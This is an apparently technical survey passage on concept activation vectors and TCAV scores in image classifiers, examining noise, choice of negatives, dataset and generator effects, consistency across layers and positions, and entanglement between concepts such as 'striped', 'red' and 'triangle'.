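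The TCAV score can stay noisy even after the direction has settled. Suppose the zebra score for one photograph has the gradient (0.1, −0.3). Its dot product with the CAV (3, 1) is zero, so a slight tilt in the CAV can make it positive or negative. Using more random images makes the tilt smaller, but the sign is still random. All the photographs share one CAV, so the dot products for several borderline photographs can change sign together.

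An exact zero must be rare in practice, but the sign of a product close to zero can take a very large number of images to settle. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments on ResNet-50, the fitted variance of the TCAV score levels off at about 0.0013 in one block and 0.0006 in the next, or standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.02. That is too little to overturn a score of 0.9, but it could change the ranking of two concepts with similar scores.

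For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the random images into several modest batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is roughly inversely proportional to the number of batches. For a stable direction, they recommend using more images per CAV.

### Counting borderline photographs as uncertain

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting the images, even for the TCAV score, because smaller batches make each CAV noisier. Suppose a photograph's true derivative is positive and twice as large as its standard error when the CAV uses all the images. The estimate then has the right sign 97.7% of the time. With five batches, each standard error is √5 times larger, and the estimate from any one batch has the right sign only 81.4% of the time. Averaging the five signs, counting positive as 1 and negative as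 0, therefore gives about 0.81, which understates how clear the evidence is. Splitting helps when a photograph's true derivative is zero, where it cuts the variance of the result from 0.25 to 0.05.

They trace the problem to the rule that turns each derivative into a yes or a no, under which a change from 0.001 to −0.001 removes a whole vote. α-TCAV replaces this rule with a gradual one and trains a single CAV on all the images:

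α-TCAV score = average of Φ(κS/τ) over the class's photographs

S is the derivative for a photograph, and τ is its standard error, estimated from the covariance of the CAV and the photograph's gradient. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is 0.977. κ sets how sharply the score responds.

With κ = 1, each photograph contributes the probability that its true derivative is positive, assuming bell-shaped noise and no prior preference for either sign. A very large κ gives the ordinary TCAV score. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging over s batches, with no more variance under the paper's model.

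In the toy layer, the four derivatives along (3, 1) were 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and −0.1. If each has a standard error of 0.2, their contributions with κ = 1 are 0.93, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.31, and the α-TCAV score is 0.80. If new random photographs move the last derivative to +0.1, the ordinary TCAV score rises from 0.75 to 1, while the α-TCAV score rises from 0.80 to 0.90.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, using ten visual attributes, ten species and 40 to 400 images per CAV. They drew new images 250 times for each setting. The CAVs' variance fell roughly as 1/N. The gradual rule hardly changed the ranking of the attributes.

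They then compared the scores with two reference directions for each attribute. The pooled direction is the average of the birds with the attribute minus the average of the birds without it. The balanced direction is the same difference calculated within each species, then averaged over species. If most birds with striped wings were woodpeckers, the pooled direction would point partly towards woodpeckers, which the balanced direction would largely avoid.

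The share of photographs with a positive derivative often differed considerably between the two references. For some of the gradual scores, the error measured against the balanced reference grew slightly as the number of images increased. Schnoor and colleagues explain that the lasting difference between the two directions became easier to see as the noise fell. A researcher who looked only at the falling variance would have thought the result was becoming more trustworthy.

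### Negatives that lack the feature

Negatives can be hard to choose, as a medical example shows. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and looked for clinical concepts such as "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" inside it. Experts had marked each feature in the images as regular, irregular or absent. With random skin images as negatives, the concept classifiers were right 50–65% of the time, not far above guessing. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images without the feature.

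The second set of CAVs was more accurate, which would normally be a reason to prefer it, but with these negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often became the most similar to each other. The CAV for regular vascular structures (visible blood vessels) had a cosine of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular ones, and zero or negative cosines with every other concept. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. Although 0.11 is small, Nicolson and colleagues had expected opposite concepts to be less similar to each other than to unrelated ones.

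They suspect that the shared negatives are responsible, and a toy layer with two neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose its average activations are (1, 2) for images without vascular structures, (4, 3) for images with regular ones, and (4, 1) for images with irregular ones. Training "regular" and "irregular" each against "absent" gives the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8 because both mostly encode that vascular structures are present. Training "regular" directly against "irregular" gives (0, 2), which contains only the difference between them.

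The TCAV scores were similar with either set of negatives, and many were consistent across layers. They also matched medical expectations, since irregular features tended to raise the melanoma score. But Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of CAVs can give meaningful scores, because one set is too inaccurate and the other doesn't seem to represent the concepts in its labels. Agreement between the two sets is therefore weak evidence that the scores are meaningful. A network that links any visible structure with cancer could produce high scores for "irregular" without distinguishing it from "regular".

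The same problem could affect texture words. If a researcher trained directions for "striped" and "dotted" against plain surfaces, both would probably encode the presence of a pattern, and they would look more alike than the network's responses to stripes and dots are.

### Other photographs of the same concept

Changing the positive images can matter just as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained CAVs for a scene-classifying ResNet-18, using the same concepts but two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, both part of Broden. Across 32 fairly common concepts, the two CAVs for each concept had an average cosine of only 0.078, so they were almost perpendicular. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

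The classifiers themselves worked well. Given a random image with the concept and a random image without it, the ADE20k classifiers gave the higher score to the image with the concept 92% of the time on average, and the Pascal classifiers did so 88% of the time. In a layer with many units, very different directions can all separate the images well.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The negative images change along with the concept images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the concept images. We also can't tell from a cosine of 0.078 how much of the difference is noise. Comparing CAVs from two halves of the same collection would help measure that.

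The choice of collection also affected other ways of explaining the same network. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 single units, each with the concept it responded to most, 60 units got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A third method predicts the network's answer from labelled concepts. Its explanation of "hockey arena" used grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, but playthings and roads with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images that resemble the network's training images.

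Their concepts were objects and parts, which appear in more varied surroundings than the textures in DTD's close-ups, so texture directions may be more stable. But DTD is the only source of textures in Broden, so researchers who rely on Broden can't repeat the comparison for "striped".

### Photographs and generated pictures

Striped pictures can also come from image generators. For *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026), Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues had three generators make 200 pictures each for 41 concepts, 13 of them from DTD. They compared the resulting CAVs with CAVs from real photographs in the last two convolutional layers of four networks. The average cosine between the real and generated CAVs was 0.54 for both Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

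The averages hide large differences between texture words, as Astolfi and colleagues show in their supplementary results:

| Concept | Flux 1.1 | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waffled | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Striped | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Dotted | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Chequered | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

"Waffled" gives much the same direction whichever generator makes the pictures, probably because the word suggests one particular grid and often an actual waffle. "Striped" can describe shirts, awnings, animals or painted walls, and each source may contain a different mixture of these. The phrase "realistic, rich, colorful surfaces" in the prompt may also have contributed to the difference. If the generated stripes were more colourful than DTD's, the direction would point partly towards colour.

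Astolfi and colleagues also found that CAVs trained on two separate subsets of one concept's images agreed better when the images were generated than when they were real, at every subset size. In the formula above, generated pictures have a smaller Σ₊ but a different **μ**₊, so using them reduces the noise but moves the direction away from the one that real photographs give. Consistent CAVs are therefore not evidence that a set of images covers everything people call striped.

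The effect on the TCAV score depends on the image generator. For "striped" and "zebra", the score averaged 0.93 with real photographs, 0.99 with Flux, 0.90 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.62 with Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion score also varied widely between networks and layers. A second measure, which accounts for how much a concept contributes to the class score, fell more steeply, from 0.195 with real photographs to 0.111 with Flux, 0.089 with GPT-Image-1 and 0.033 with Stable Diffusion. One possible reason is that some of DTD's striped photographs show zebras, which could tie the direction from real photographs more closely to the zebra class.

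For "woven" and the class "overskirt", changing the images reversed the conclusion. The average TCAV score was 0.05 with both real photographs and Stable Diffusion images, but above 0.6 with the other two generators. With those two, the scores varied about as much as if nearly all were close to 0 or 1. That is expected so near the output, where TCAV scores are often all or nothing, so a moderate change in the direction can flip the result.

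### Retraining the network

A finding about stripes could also depend on the training run. Training starts from random weights and presents the photographs in random order, so two runs of the same program give two different networks. If "striped" matters to the zebra score in only one of them, the finding doesn't hold for networks of that kind in general. Nobody seems to have published a test of texture CAVs on copies of a vision network retrained from scratch.

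Schnoor and colleagues repeated their bird experiment with three random seeds, but they retrained only the final part of the network and kept the ResNet-18 activations fixed. Astolfi and colleagues' results are more informative because they used four networks with different designs and separate training runs. With real photographs, the average "striped" score for zebras was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across the networks and layers. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular training run. But all four networks learned from ImageNet, and all the CAVs came from the same DTD photographs, so a bias in either dataset could also explain the agreement.

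Comparing the directions themselves takes more care, because unit one in one network need not correspond to unit one in another. Suppose a retrained copy of the toy network is identical except that its two units are in the opposite order. Its direction for stripes is then (1, 3) instead of (3, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is only 0.6, even though the networks do the same thing.

One solution is to run the same new photographs through both networks, score each photograph along each network's own CAV, and check whether the scores rise and fall together. In the toy example, the scores would match exactly. A researcher can also compare the networks' TCAV scores, or how each network's output changes when its direction is removed.

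Another solution is to line up the two activation spaces first. Using photographs that weren't used to train the CAVs, the researcher finds the rotation (allowing reflections) that brings the first network's activations as close as possible to the second's. She then applies it to the first network's CAV and computes the cosine with the second's. A more flexible linear map might fit better, but the comparison would then depend on how she made the CAVs. If a matrix M turns one network's activations into the other's, a difference of means also changes by M, whereas a classifier's weights change by the inverse of M's transpose. These two matrices are the same when M is a rotation.

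She would also need to compare other textures. If the rotated "striped" direction were as close to the second network's "zigzagged" direction as to its "striped" one, the match would show only that both networks respond to busy patterns. She should also train several CAVs in each network, since two CAVs trained on different photographs can disagree even when the networks are identical.

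## Is the direction the same in every layer and at every place in the image?

Two layers often have different numbers of units, so a direction in one can't be compared with a direction in the other by cosine. Nicolson and colleagues instead compared how a step along each direction affects the rest of the network. They also tested whether a direction depends on where in the image the concept appears. For both questions they used ordinary photographs and Elements, a set of artificial images that let them decide in advance what a network had to rely on.

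### Elements, a dataset with known answers

An Elements image shows four simple objects. A program sets each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and shifts the texture slightly so that spots don't always fall at the same distance from the edge. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures: solid, spotted and diagonally striped. The classes are combinations such as "striped squares" and "spotted cyan triangles", and one image can belong to many of them.

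Nicolson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on these images, and it reached 99.98% accuracy on new ones. To do that well, it must use both texture and shape and keep track of which object has which, because an image with a striped square and a solid triangle contains stripes and a triangle but no striped triangle. We can't be as sure that a network uses stripes to recognize zebras in photographs. The researchers can also forbid combinations, for example by letting only triangles be red, or put all the stripes on one side of the image. However, "striped" here means one diagonal pattern on flat shapes, with little of the variety that makes the word difficult in photographs.

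### The same step in two layers

Let **a** be an image's activations in an earlier layer, and let f(**a**) be the activations that the network computes from them in a later layer. For a direction **v**₁ in the earlier layer and a direction **v**₂ in the later one, the consistency condition of Nicolson and colleagues is then that, for every image,

f(**a** + **v**₁) = f(**a**) + **v**₂

If this holds, everything after the later layer receives the same input whichever step the researcher takes, so both steps have the same effect on the network's output.

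Subtracting f(**a**) from both sides shows how demanding this is. The earlier step has to cause exactly the same change in the later layer whatever the image. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f has the form

f(**a**) = g(**a**) + M**a** + **b**

Here M is a matrix, **b** is a constant vector, and g is a function that has the same value after every step of **v**₁. Adding **v**₁ to the input therefore changes the output only by M**v**₁, so **v**₂ must equal M**v**₁. A purely linear f meets the condition. A network could in principle contain a repeating function, but it would be a strange coincidence if that function repeated along the direction for stripes.

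The two-unit layer from the earlier sections shows how directions in two layers can be inconsistent. Suppose the next layer has one unit, which subtracts 2 from the activation of unit one and turns negative results into zero. A small step of (0.3, 0.1) along the direction for stripes raises the new unit from 2 to 2.3 for the striped photograph at (4, 2) but leaves it at zero for the random photograph at (1, 3). No single step in the later layer can match both changes, so the directions are inconsistent. The unit also rises by 0.3 for the other striped photograph, at (5, 4), so the layers do match on striped photographs. The directions fail to meet the definition only because it covers the other photographs as well.

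Nearly every useful network will fail this test for nearly every concept, because a network needs the thresholds that break consistency to compute anything more than a weighted sum. Nicolson and colleagues call the result unsurprising. A failure therefore doesn't show that the two layers hold unrelated concepts, and it is more informative to measure how badly a pair of directions fails.

### How far "striped" is from consistent

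They measured this in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The consistency error is the distance between the two sides of the equation, ‖f(**a** + **v**₁) − (f(**a**) + **v**₂)‖, and the steps were about 1% of the average length of the activations, so that the altered activations stayed realistic. With the CAV for "striped" as **v**₁, they tried several choices of **v**₂:

- the "striped" CAV that they trained in the later layer in the usual way
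- a vector that they adjusted step by step to make the error as small as possible
- CAVs that separate one set of random photographs from another
- directions made of random numbers

The optimised vector had the smallest error, though it was still above zero. The ordinary "striped" CAV had the next smallest, below the random baselines. Changing the length of the later step did not substantially affect the smallest achievable error, so the mismatch is mostly in direction.

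These baselines split the error into two parts. The first is the error that remains with the optimised vector. Assuming the optimisation worked, this error comes from the network's non-linearity, and no vector could remove it. The second is the ordinary CAV's extra error, which comes from how researchers find CAVs. Some of this is probably noise, since the CAVs in the two layers came from different random photographs.

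The experiment is good evidence that the "striped" directions in different layers are related, but they could be related only loosely, because even a weak match beats the random baselines. Suppose the earlier step causes a change of length one in the later layer, and the candidate **v**₂ also has length one. If c is the cosine between them, the error is √(2 − 2c). A random direction has a cosine near zero and an error of about 1.41. A cosine of only 0.1 lowers the error to 1.34, and 0.5 lowers it to 1.

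Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different components of the same concept. As evidence, they show pictures that a program adjusted until the activations lay far along a CAV. For "car", the pictures for earlier layers contained many boxy shapes but no recognisable car, while those for later layers contained whole sections of cars. This fits their suggestion, but such pictures are hard to interpret, and it is easier to imagine such a change between layers for a car than for stripes.

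### Looser comparisons between layers

A less strict test would check whether the earlier step moves the later activations in the right direction, without requiring exactly the same movement each time. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) used such a test in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. For each concept in a later layer, they averaged the activations of image pieces that show it. They then measured the share of those pieces for which a small step along an earlier concept's direction should bring the activations closer to that average. In two networks, concepts with stronger chains of such links to a class tended to go with higher scores for that class.

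Kowal and colleagues let an algorithm group the image pieces instead of starting from words, so they didn't test "striped" itself. But their method would be easy to apply to it. One could shift the activations in an early layer along the "striped" direction and check whether this brings the later activations closer to the average for striped photographs more often than to the average for zigzagged ones.

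Research on text suggests also comparing the pattern of similarities among concepts from layer to layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) follows the directions for mathematical concepts through the layers of four language models. In these models each layer adds its output to a running vector with a fixed number of entries, so directions in different layers can be compared by cosine. The cosine was 0.88 to 0.90 for neighbouring layers and fell further with distance. Directions for made-up concepts drifted just as much, so the drift comes from the network rather than the concepts. The pattern of similarities among all the concepts hardly changed, with a match of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the directions in every layer came from the same texts, with the same accidental quirks.

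A rotation of the whole space would produce this result, since it turns every direction but preserves the angles between them. If something similar happened in image classifiers, the directions for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" could all turn from layer to layer while "striped" stayed closer to "zigzagged" than to "dotted". *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares a concept's directions in the first and last of the layers where a transformer forms it, and reports an average cosine of only 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. After that the direction seems to change little, at least in the next layer.

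### Different layers, different TCAV scores

Differences between directions matter only if they lead to different conclusions about the network, and for "striped" in ResNet-50 they sometimes did. Nicolson and colleagues could recover the word with more than 96% accuracy in every layer they tested, yet the TCAV scores for tigers and leopards changed sharply in the second-to-last block of layers. In that block, "striped" appeared to raise the network's scores for both animals, while in the earlier layers, neither class appeared sensitive to it.

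The late-block result for the leopard looks odd because leopards have spots, not stripes. The direction in that block may represent something like "animal with a patterned coat", possibly because DTD's striped photographs include zebras. TCAV scores also tend to be more extreme near the output. Accuracy is high in every layer, so it can't be used to decide which layer's result to trust.

A similar conflict appeared in Elements, where the researchers know more about the right answer. For the class "solid red squares", the shape "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers recognised shapes with at least 93% accuracy in both layers. The positive score is misleading because crosses are not evidence for red squares.

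Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are by calculating the agreement between layers for each pair of a concept and a class. The agreement is |2p − 1|, where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average score of random CAVs. With eight layers, the agreement is 1 if all eight fall on the same side of that average, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

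| | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Small network on Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.868 | 0.841 |
| Pairs at or below 0.5 | 14% | 23% |
| Pairs at exactly 0 | 2.1% | 5.5% |

If each of eight layers fell on either side at random, the average agreement would be about 0.27, and 93% of the pairs would be at or below 0.5. The layers therefore agree far more than they would by chance. But one pair in seven is still a considerable risk for someone who tests only one layer.

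The averages are weaker evidence about texture words than they seem, because only three of the 16 concepts in the ImageNet test are textures ("striped", "polka" and "meshed"). The others are things such as roads, boats and snow. The measure also records only whether a score is above or below the random average, and it is meant for significant scores. It might therefore count a pair like "striped" and "tiger" as perfect agreement, even though the pair shows no significant influence in the early layers and a strong one later.

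Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the same problem with an object, "dog". They computed its TCAV scores on all thousand ImageNet classes, which include more than a hundred dog breeds. Moving towards "dog" raised the scores of the breeds about 70% of the time, but in several late layers the breeds didn't stand out from the other classes. They attribute this to directions that had captured something other than dogs, since the classifiers in those layers could still separate the photographs.

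### Merging the layers into one direction

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and reporting all the scores. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, instead combine the layers' CAVs into a single "global" one. Their method has three stages:

1. For each layer, a small network compresses the CAVs to a fixed length, and a matching decoder learns to restore them.
2. Another network learns to bring the compressed CAVs for one concept close together, whichever layer they come from, and to keep them away from CAVs made from random photographs.
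3. A third network weighs the results against each other and averages them into one vector. The decoders turn this vector back into a direction for each layer, and the researcher computes TCAV scores as usual.

The table gives the average TCAV score for zebras across layers, with the standard deviation between layers, before and after merging.

| | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
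| Striped, before | 0.783 ± 0.185 | 0.593 ± 0.073 | 0.601 ± 0.145 |
| Striped, after | 0.699 ± 0.042 | 0.597 ± 0.050 | 0.600 ± 0.017 |
| Zigzagged, before | 0.647 ± 0.232 | 0.578 ± 0.051 | 0.618 ± 0.095 |
| Zigzagged, after | 0.503 ± 0.027 | 0.597 ± 0.049 | 0.628 ± 0.031 |
| Dotted, before | 0.463 ± 0.218 | 0.470 ± 0.063 | 0.484 ± 0.130 |
| Dotted, after | 0.373 ± 0.019 | 0.479 ± 0.046 | 0.408 ± 0.021 |

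The scores vary much less after merging, and in GoogLeNet the gap between stripes and zigzags widens. He and colleagues conclude that meaningful concepts keep high scores while unrelated ones no longer get inflated scores. But in ResNet50V2 the merged scores for stripes and zigzags are equal, and in MobileNetV2 the score for zigzags is slightly higher. The steadier scores in those two networks therefore give no reason to think that stripes matter more than zigzags for recognizing a zebra.

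The steadiness is also less impressive than it looks, because the method trains for it. The third stage tries to make the TCAV scores vary as little as possible between layers and to keep the merged direction close to the original CAVs. The results in the table come from weighting the first goal three times as heavily as the second. With the weights reversed, the standard deviation for stripes in GoogLeNet was 0.192, slightly more than before merging. Across the settings the team tried, the average score for stripes ranged from 0.51 to 0.84. When they dropped the second goal entirely, the scores settled near 0.5 in every layer, which made them consistent but uninformative.

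Some evidence suggests that the merged direction is more than a compromise between the separate ones. In a few example pictures, heat maps for the merged "striped" direction covered the zebra's body, whereas maps for the separate directions also covered parts of the sky. The merged direction was also harder to manipulate. When He and colleagues altered photographs of dots so that their activations in one block of GoogLeNet resembled those of stripes, the ordinary score for "dotted" and "zebra" in that block rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the merged score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. But a plain average over many layers would also be less affected by tampering with one of them.

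It remains unclear whether merging reveals one concept or averages several. If an early layer represents thin parallel lines and a late one represents striped coats, their average may be something that neither layer uses, and a score of 0.7 in both would hide the difference. A better test would check whether the merged direction separates new striped photographs from zigzagged ones in each layer at least as well as that layer's own CAV does, instead of relying on the scores' variance.

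### Letting the last layer stand in for the others

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, use the network's penultimate layer as a substitute for the layers before it. This layer averages each channel over the whole image, just before the final weighted sums. (Nicolson and colleagues use "penultimate" for an earlier block.) As in the last block of GoogLeNet, a concept in this layer has the same influence on a class's score for every photograph. That influence equals the dot product of the CAV with the class's weights, so the researcher doesn't have to run any photographs of the class through the network. On pictures of faces, this saved 13% to 32% of the computing time.

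The shortcut is useful only if the earlier layers would give similar scores. Aslam and colleagues measure the agreement between two layers as one minus the difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts and classes. On four image datasets and one text dataset, they find that agreement is mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers. They also argue that much of the disagreement in earlier research came from using an SVM, and that the difference of means gives more consistent results.

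Stripes are the exception. For ImageNet, Aslam and colleagues tested only "striped", on animals including zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. The table shows how closely each of the five blocks before the averaging layer agrees with that layer.

| Blocks before the averaging layer | ResNet-50, difference of means | ResNet-50, SVM | Inception V3, difference of means | Inception V3, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
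| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

The perfect agreement in the first row follows from arithmetic, because only averaging separates that block from the next layer, and averaging the activations and subtracting the means give the same result in either order. A block that returned an uninformative 0.5 every time would have an agreement of at least 0.5, so a figure of 0.24 means that the early block's scores usually led to the opposite conclusion about whether stripes raise an animal's score. In ResNet-50, the shift occurs in roughly the same part of the network where Nicolson and colleagues saw the scores for tigers and leopards change.

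Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for ImageNet because its scores agree better between layers. But its scores for stripes in ResNet-50 varied almost three times as much between training runs as those from the difference of means, with average standard deviations of 0.134 and 0.047. Choosing a classifier because its scores agree between layers also assumes that they should agree, which is in doubt. E-TCAV seems a reasonable shortcut for the end of a network, but it can't show how the earlier layers process stripes.

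### Stripes on the left

Position raises a similar problem within a single layer. The usual classifier has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can give a channel a large weight on the left of the image and none on the right. To see whether it has done so, Nicolson and colleagues cut the CAV back into positions and compute the length of each piece:

S(h, w) = √(sum over channels of v(h, w, channel)²)

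They call these lengths *spatial norms*. In a layer with two positions and two channels, a CAV might have the weights (3, −3) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The norms are 4.2 and 0, so nothing on the right can affect the TCAV score. A simple average of the weights would be zero on both sides, so it wouldn't show this difference.

The norms depended on where the stripes were in the example images. When all the stripes in the Elements examples were on the left, the norms were high on the left and close to zero on the right. When the researchers greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped photographs, the norms shifted accordingly. With ordinary striped photographs, the norms were even across the image, but only after averaging over many CAVs. Each single CAV had an uneven pattern that changed with the random photographs, so a researcher who trains just one "striped" CAV will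 get one that is weighted somewhat towards certain positions by chance.

To test whether position affects the network's decisions, Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements. For that class, the directions for "striped" and "striped on the left" both had high TCAV scores, while the score for "striped on the right" often didn't differ significantly from that of random CAVs. The network has to use position to recognise this class, so the experiment mainly shows that the method works. With the ImageNet network, they also found that for some classes, such as "anemone fish", a concept had opposite influences at the edges and in the middle of the image.

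The same channels may still respond to stripes on the left and on the right of an image, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. So the network doesn't necessarily have a separate code for each side. To ignore position, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add up each channel's values over the image and train the classifier on the totals. In a layer with 7 × 7 positions and 2,048 channels, this reduces the classifier's weights from 100,352 to 2,048. The change made the classifier for "building" much less likely to rely on an upper corner of the image. The researchers suspect that the corner stood out because networks surround an image with zeros before filtering it, which lets units near the border detect where they are. Adding over positions also brought the TCAV scores for unrelated classes closer to 50%.

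#### What full-frame textures teach a classifier

A classifier that uses channel totals can also miss textures that cover only a small part of the image if it was trained on DTD, whose textures fill the frame. Suppose the image has 49 positions, and stripes add 1 to a channel's total at each position they cover. A full-frame striped photograph then scores 49 and a plain one scores 0, so the natural cut-off is 24.5. A zebra that covers ten positions scores 10, and the classifier labels the photograph "not striped", however bold the stripes are. A classifier with a separate weight for each position has much the same problem, since it also learned from photographs with stripes at every position.

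This affects the TCAV score, because a step along such a CAV adds stripes at every position, including the grass and sky around the zebra. If stripes on the animal would raise the zebra score at a rate of 0.5 and stripes on the background would lower it at a rate of 0.8, the derivative is −0.3. The photograph then counts as evidence that stripes make "zebra" less likely, even though the network does use the stripes on the animal. If stripes on the background lowered the score at a rate of only 0.2, the derivative would be positive. So the TCAV score for "striped" partly reflects how the network reacts to stripes in the background. Setting the CAV to zero outside the animal would separate the two effects, at least in layers where each position still describes mainly its own part of the image.

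That separation is harder in transformers, because attention mixes information between patches. Nicolson and colleagues say that spatial norms can't be used to visualize position in these networks. But when they fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on the Elements images with left and right classes, its TCAV scores also differed between concepts on the left and on the right. The differences were substantially smaller than in a ResNet-50, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

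## Can one texture be separated from other textures, colours and objects?

The direction for "striped" may also respond to banded rock, zebras or the colour red. This can happen for several reasons, and each needs to be handled differently.

Some texture words overlap in meaning. "Striped" and "banded" fit many of the same photographs, and Cimpoi and colleagues allowed for this by giving each DTD image one or more of the 47 words. A network that responded similarly to both words would only be reflecting English usage. Textures and objects can also occur together. Nearly every zebra has stripes, so training on photographs does little to make a network represent zebras and stripes separately. A classifier can also learn a coincidence in its examples, such as the colour red if most of the striped photographs happened to be red.

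Better photographs should remove the accident. They won't remove an overlap in meaning, or a link that the network itself has learned.

### Measuring overlap

Nicolson and colleagues define entanglement by how images of one concept score along another concept's direction. Let **v** be the direction for "striped", **a**⁺ the activations for an image that contains red, and **a**⁻ the activations for an image that doesn't. The direction is entangled with red if, for every such pair of images,

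**a**⁺ · **v** > **a**⁻ · **v**

This is a strict condition, since one image without red that outscored one red image would break it. In practice, they check whether the red images as a group score higher than random ones. They also compare the directions themselves by cosine similarity:

cos(**v**₁, **v**₂) = (**v**₁ · **v**₂) / (‖**v**₁‖ ‖**v**₂‖)

Here ‖**v**‖ is the length of **v**. If **v**₂ is a difference of means, **v**₁ · **v**₂ is the average score along **v**₁ of images with the second concept, minus the average score of images without it. A positive cosine then means that images with the second concept score higher on average. If **v**₂ comes from an SVM, the cosine and the difference in average scores can have opposite signs, because the SVM's direction isn't the difference between the averages.

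For each concept, Nicolson's team trained 30 directions with different random negatives. They averaged the cosines only over pairs with different negatives, because shared negatives can make two directions look alike.

### Red triangles

To see how an association in the data affects the directions, Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements, their artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes. This simpler form of it had three colours, four shapes and three textures. The versions differed only in how they linked red and triangles:

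- In the independent version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- In the partly linked version, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be blue or green.
- In the fully linked version, every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red.

The directions for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the independent version and a small positive similarity in the partly linked version. In the fully linked version, they were almost as similar as two directions for the same concept.

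The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. Only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the independent version, but "red" did too in the partly linked version. The 5,000 test images included 2,374 with striped triangles, and the network misclassified none of them. Nicolson's team conclude that the network probably doesn't use red, and that the overlap between the directions made the score misleading.

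A toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose each image contains one object, unit one is 1 for red objects, unit two is 1 for triangles, and both are otherwise 0. In the partly linked version, every red object is a triangle, so red objects average (1, 1). If the nine permitted combinations of colour and shape are equally common, a quarter of the other objects are triangles, so these average (0, 0.25). The difference of means for "red" is then (1, 0.75), although the network keeps colour and shape in separate units. If the score for "striped triangles" rises with unit two and ignores unit one, a step along (1, 0.75) raises it for every image, and "red" gets a TCAV score of 1. Even a direction of (1, 0.05) would give the same TCAV score, which depends only on whether each derivative is positive.

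The absence of mistakes only shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a triangle, since it would otherwise miss the blue and green striped triangles. It could still treat red as an extra sign of a triangle and never make a mistake, because everything red in this version is a triangle. Showing it a striped red square would be a better test.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the overlap comes from the network, the classifier's examples or both, because the concept images apparently followed the same rule as each network's training images. In the toy network, the overlap comes entirely from the examples. Adding enough red squares, circles and pluses to the examples to make triangles equally common among red and non-red objects would change the direction to (1, 0).

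#### Why "red" also means "not blue"

The directions for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines. For example, an object in Elements has only one colour, and the direction for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the "red" direction means "red, not blue and not green", and that the network has encoded that one colour makes the others less likely.

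Some of this may be arithmetic. Suppose a network has a separate unit for each of the three colours. Red objects give (1, 0, 0) and the others average (0, ½, ½), so the difference of means for "red" is (1, −½, −½). For "blue" it is (−½, 1, −½), and the cosine between them is −0.5, even though the units have nothing to do with each other. With *k* equally common colours, the same calculation gives

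cos = −1 / (*k* − 1)

For six colours the result is −0.2. This fits the finding that negative similarities were weaker in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours. Nicolson's team also suspected that the number of concepts in a group was responsible, and doubted that such neat groups would appear in natural images.

The same effect would influence texture directions. Kim and colleagues trained relative CAVs for "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged", using each texture as a negative for the others. If the three textures were equally different from one another, their directions would have cosines of −0.5, and "striped" would also mean "not dotted, not zigzagged". With all 47 DTD words in one group, the cosines would be only about −0.02.

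#### Natural photographs

Nicolson and colleagues also compared directions in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the associations were less clear but mostly made sense. Their examples are scenes and objects rather than textures. "Field" was most similar to "grass" and "earth", and "sidewalk" to "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity between "sidewalk" and "hedge" probably arose because many of the hedge photographs also showed a path or road.

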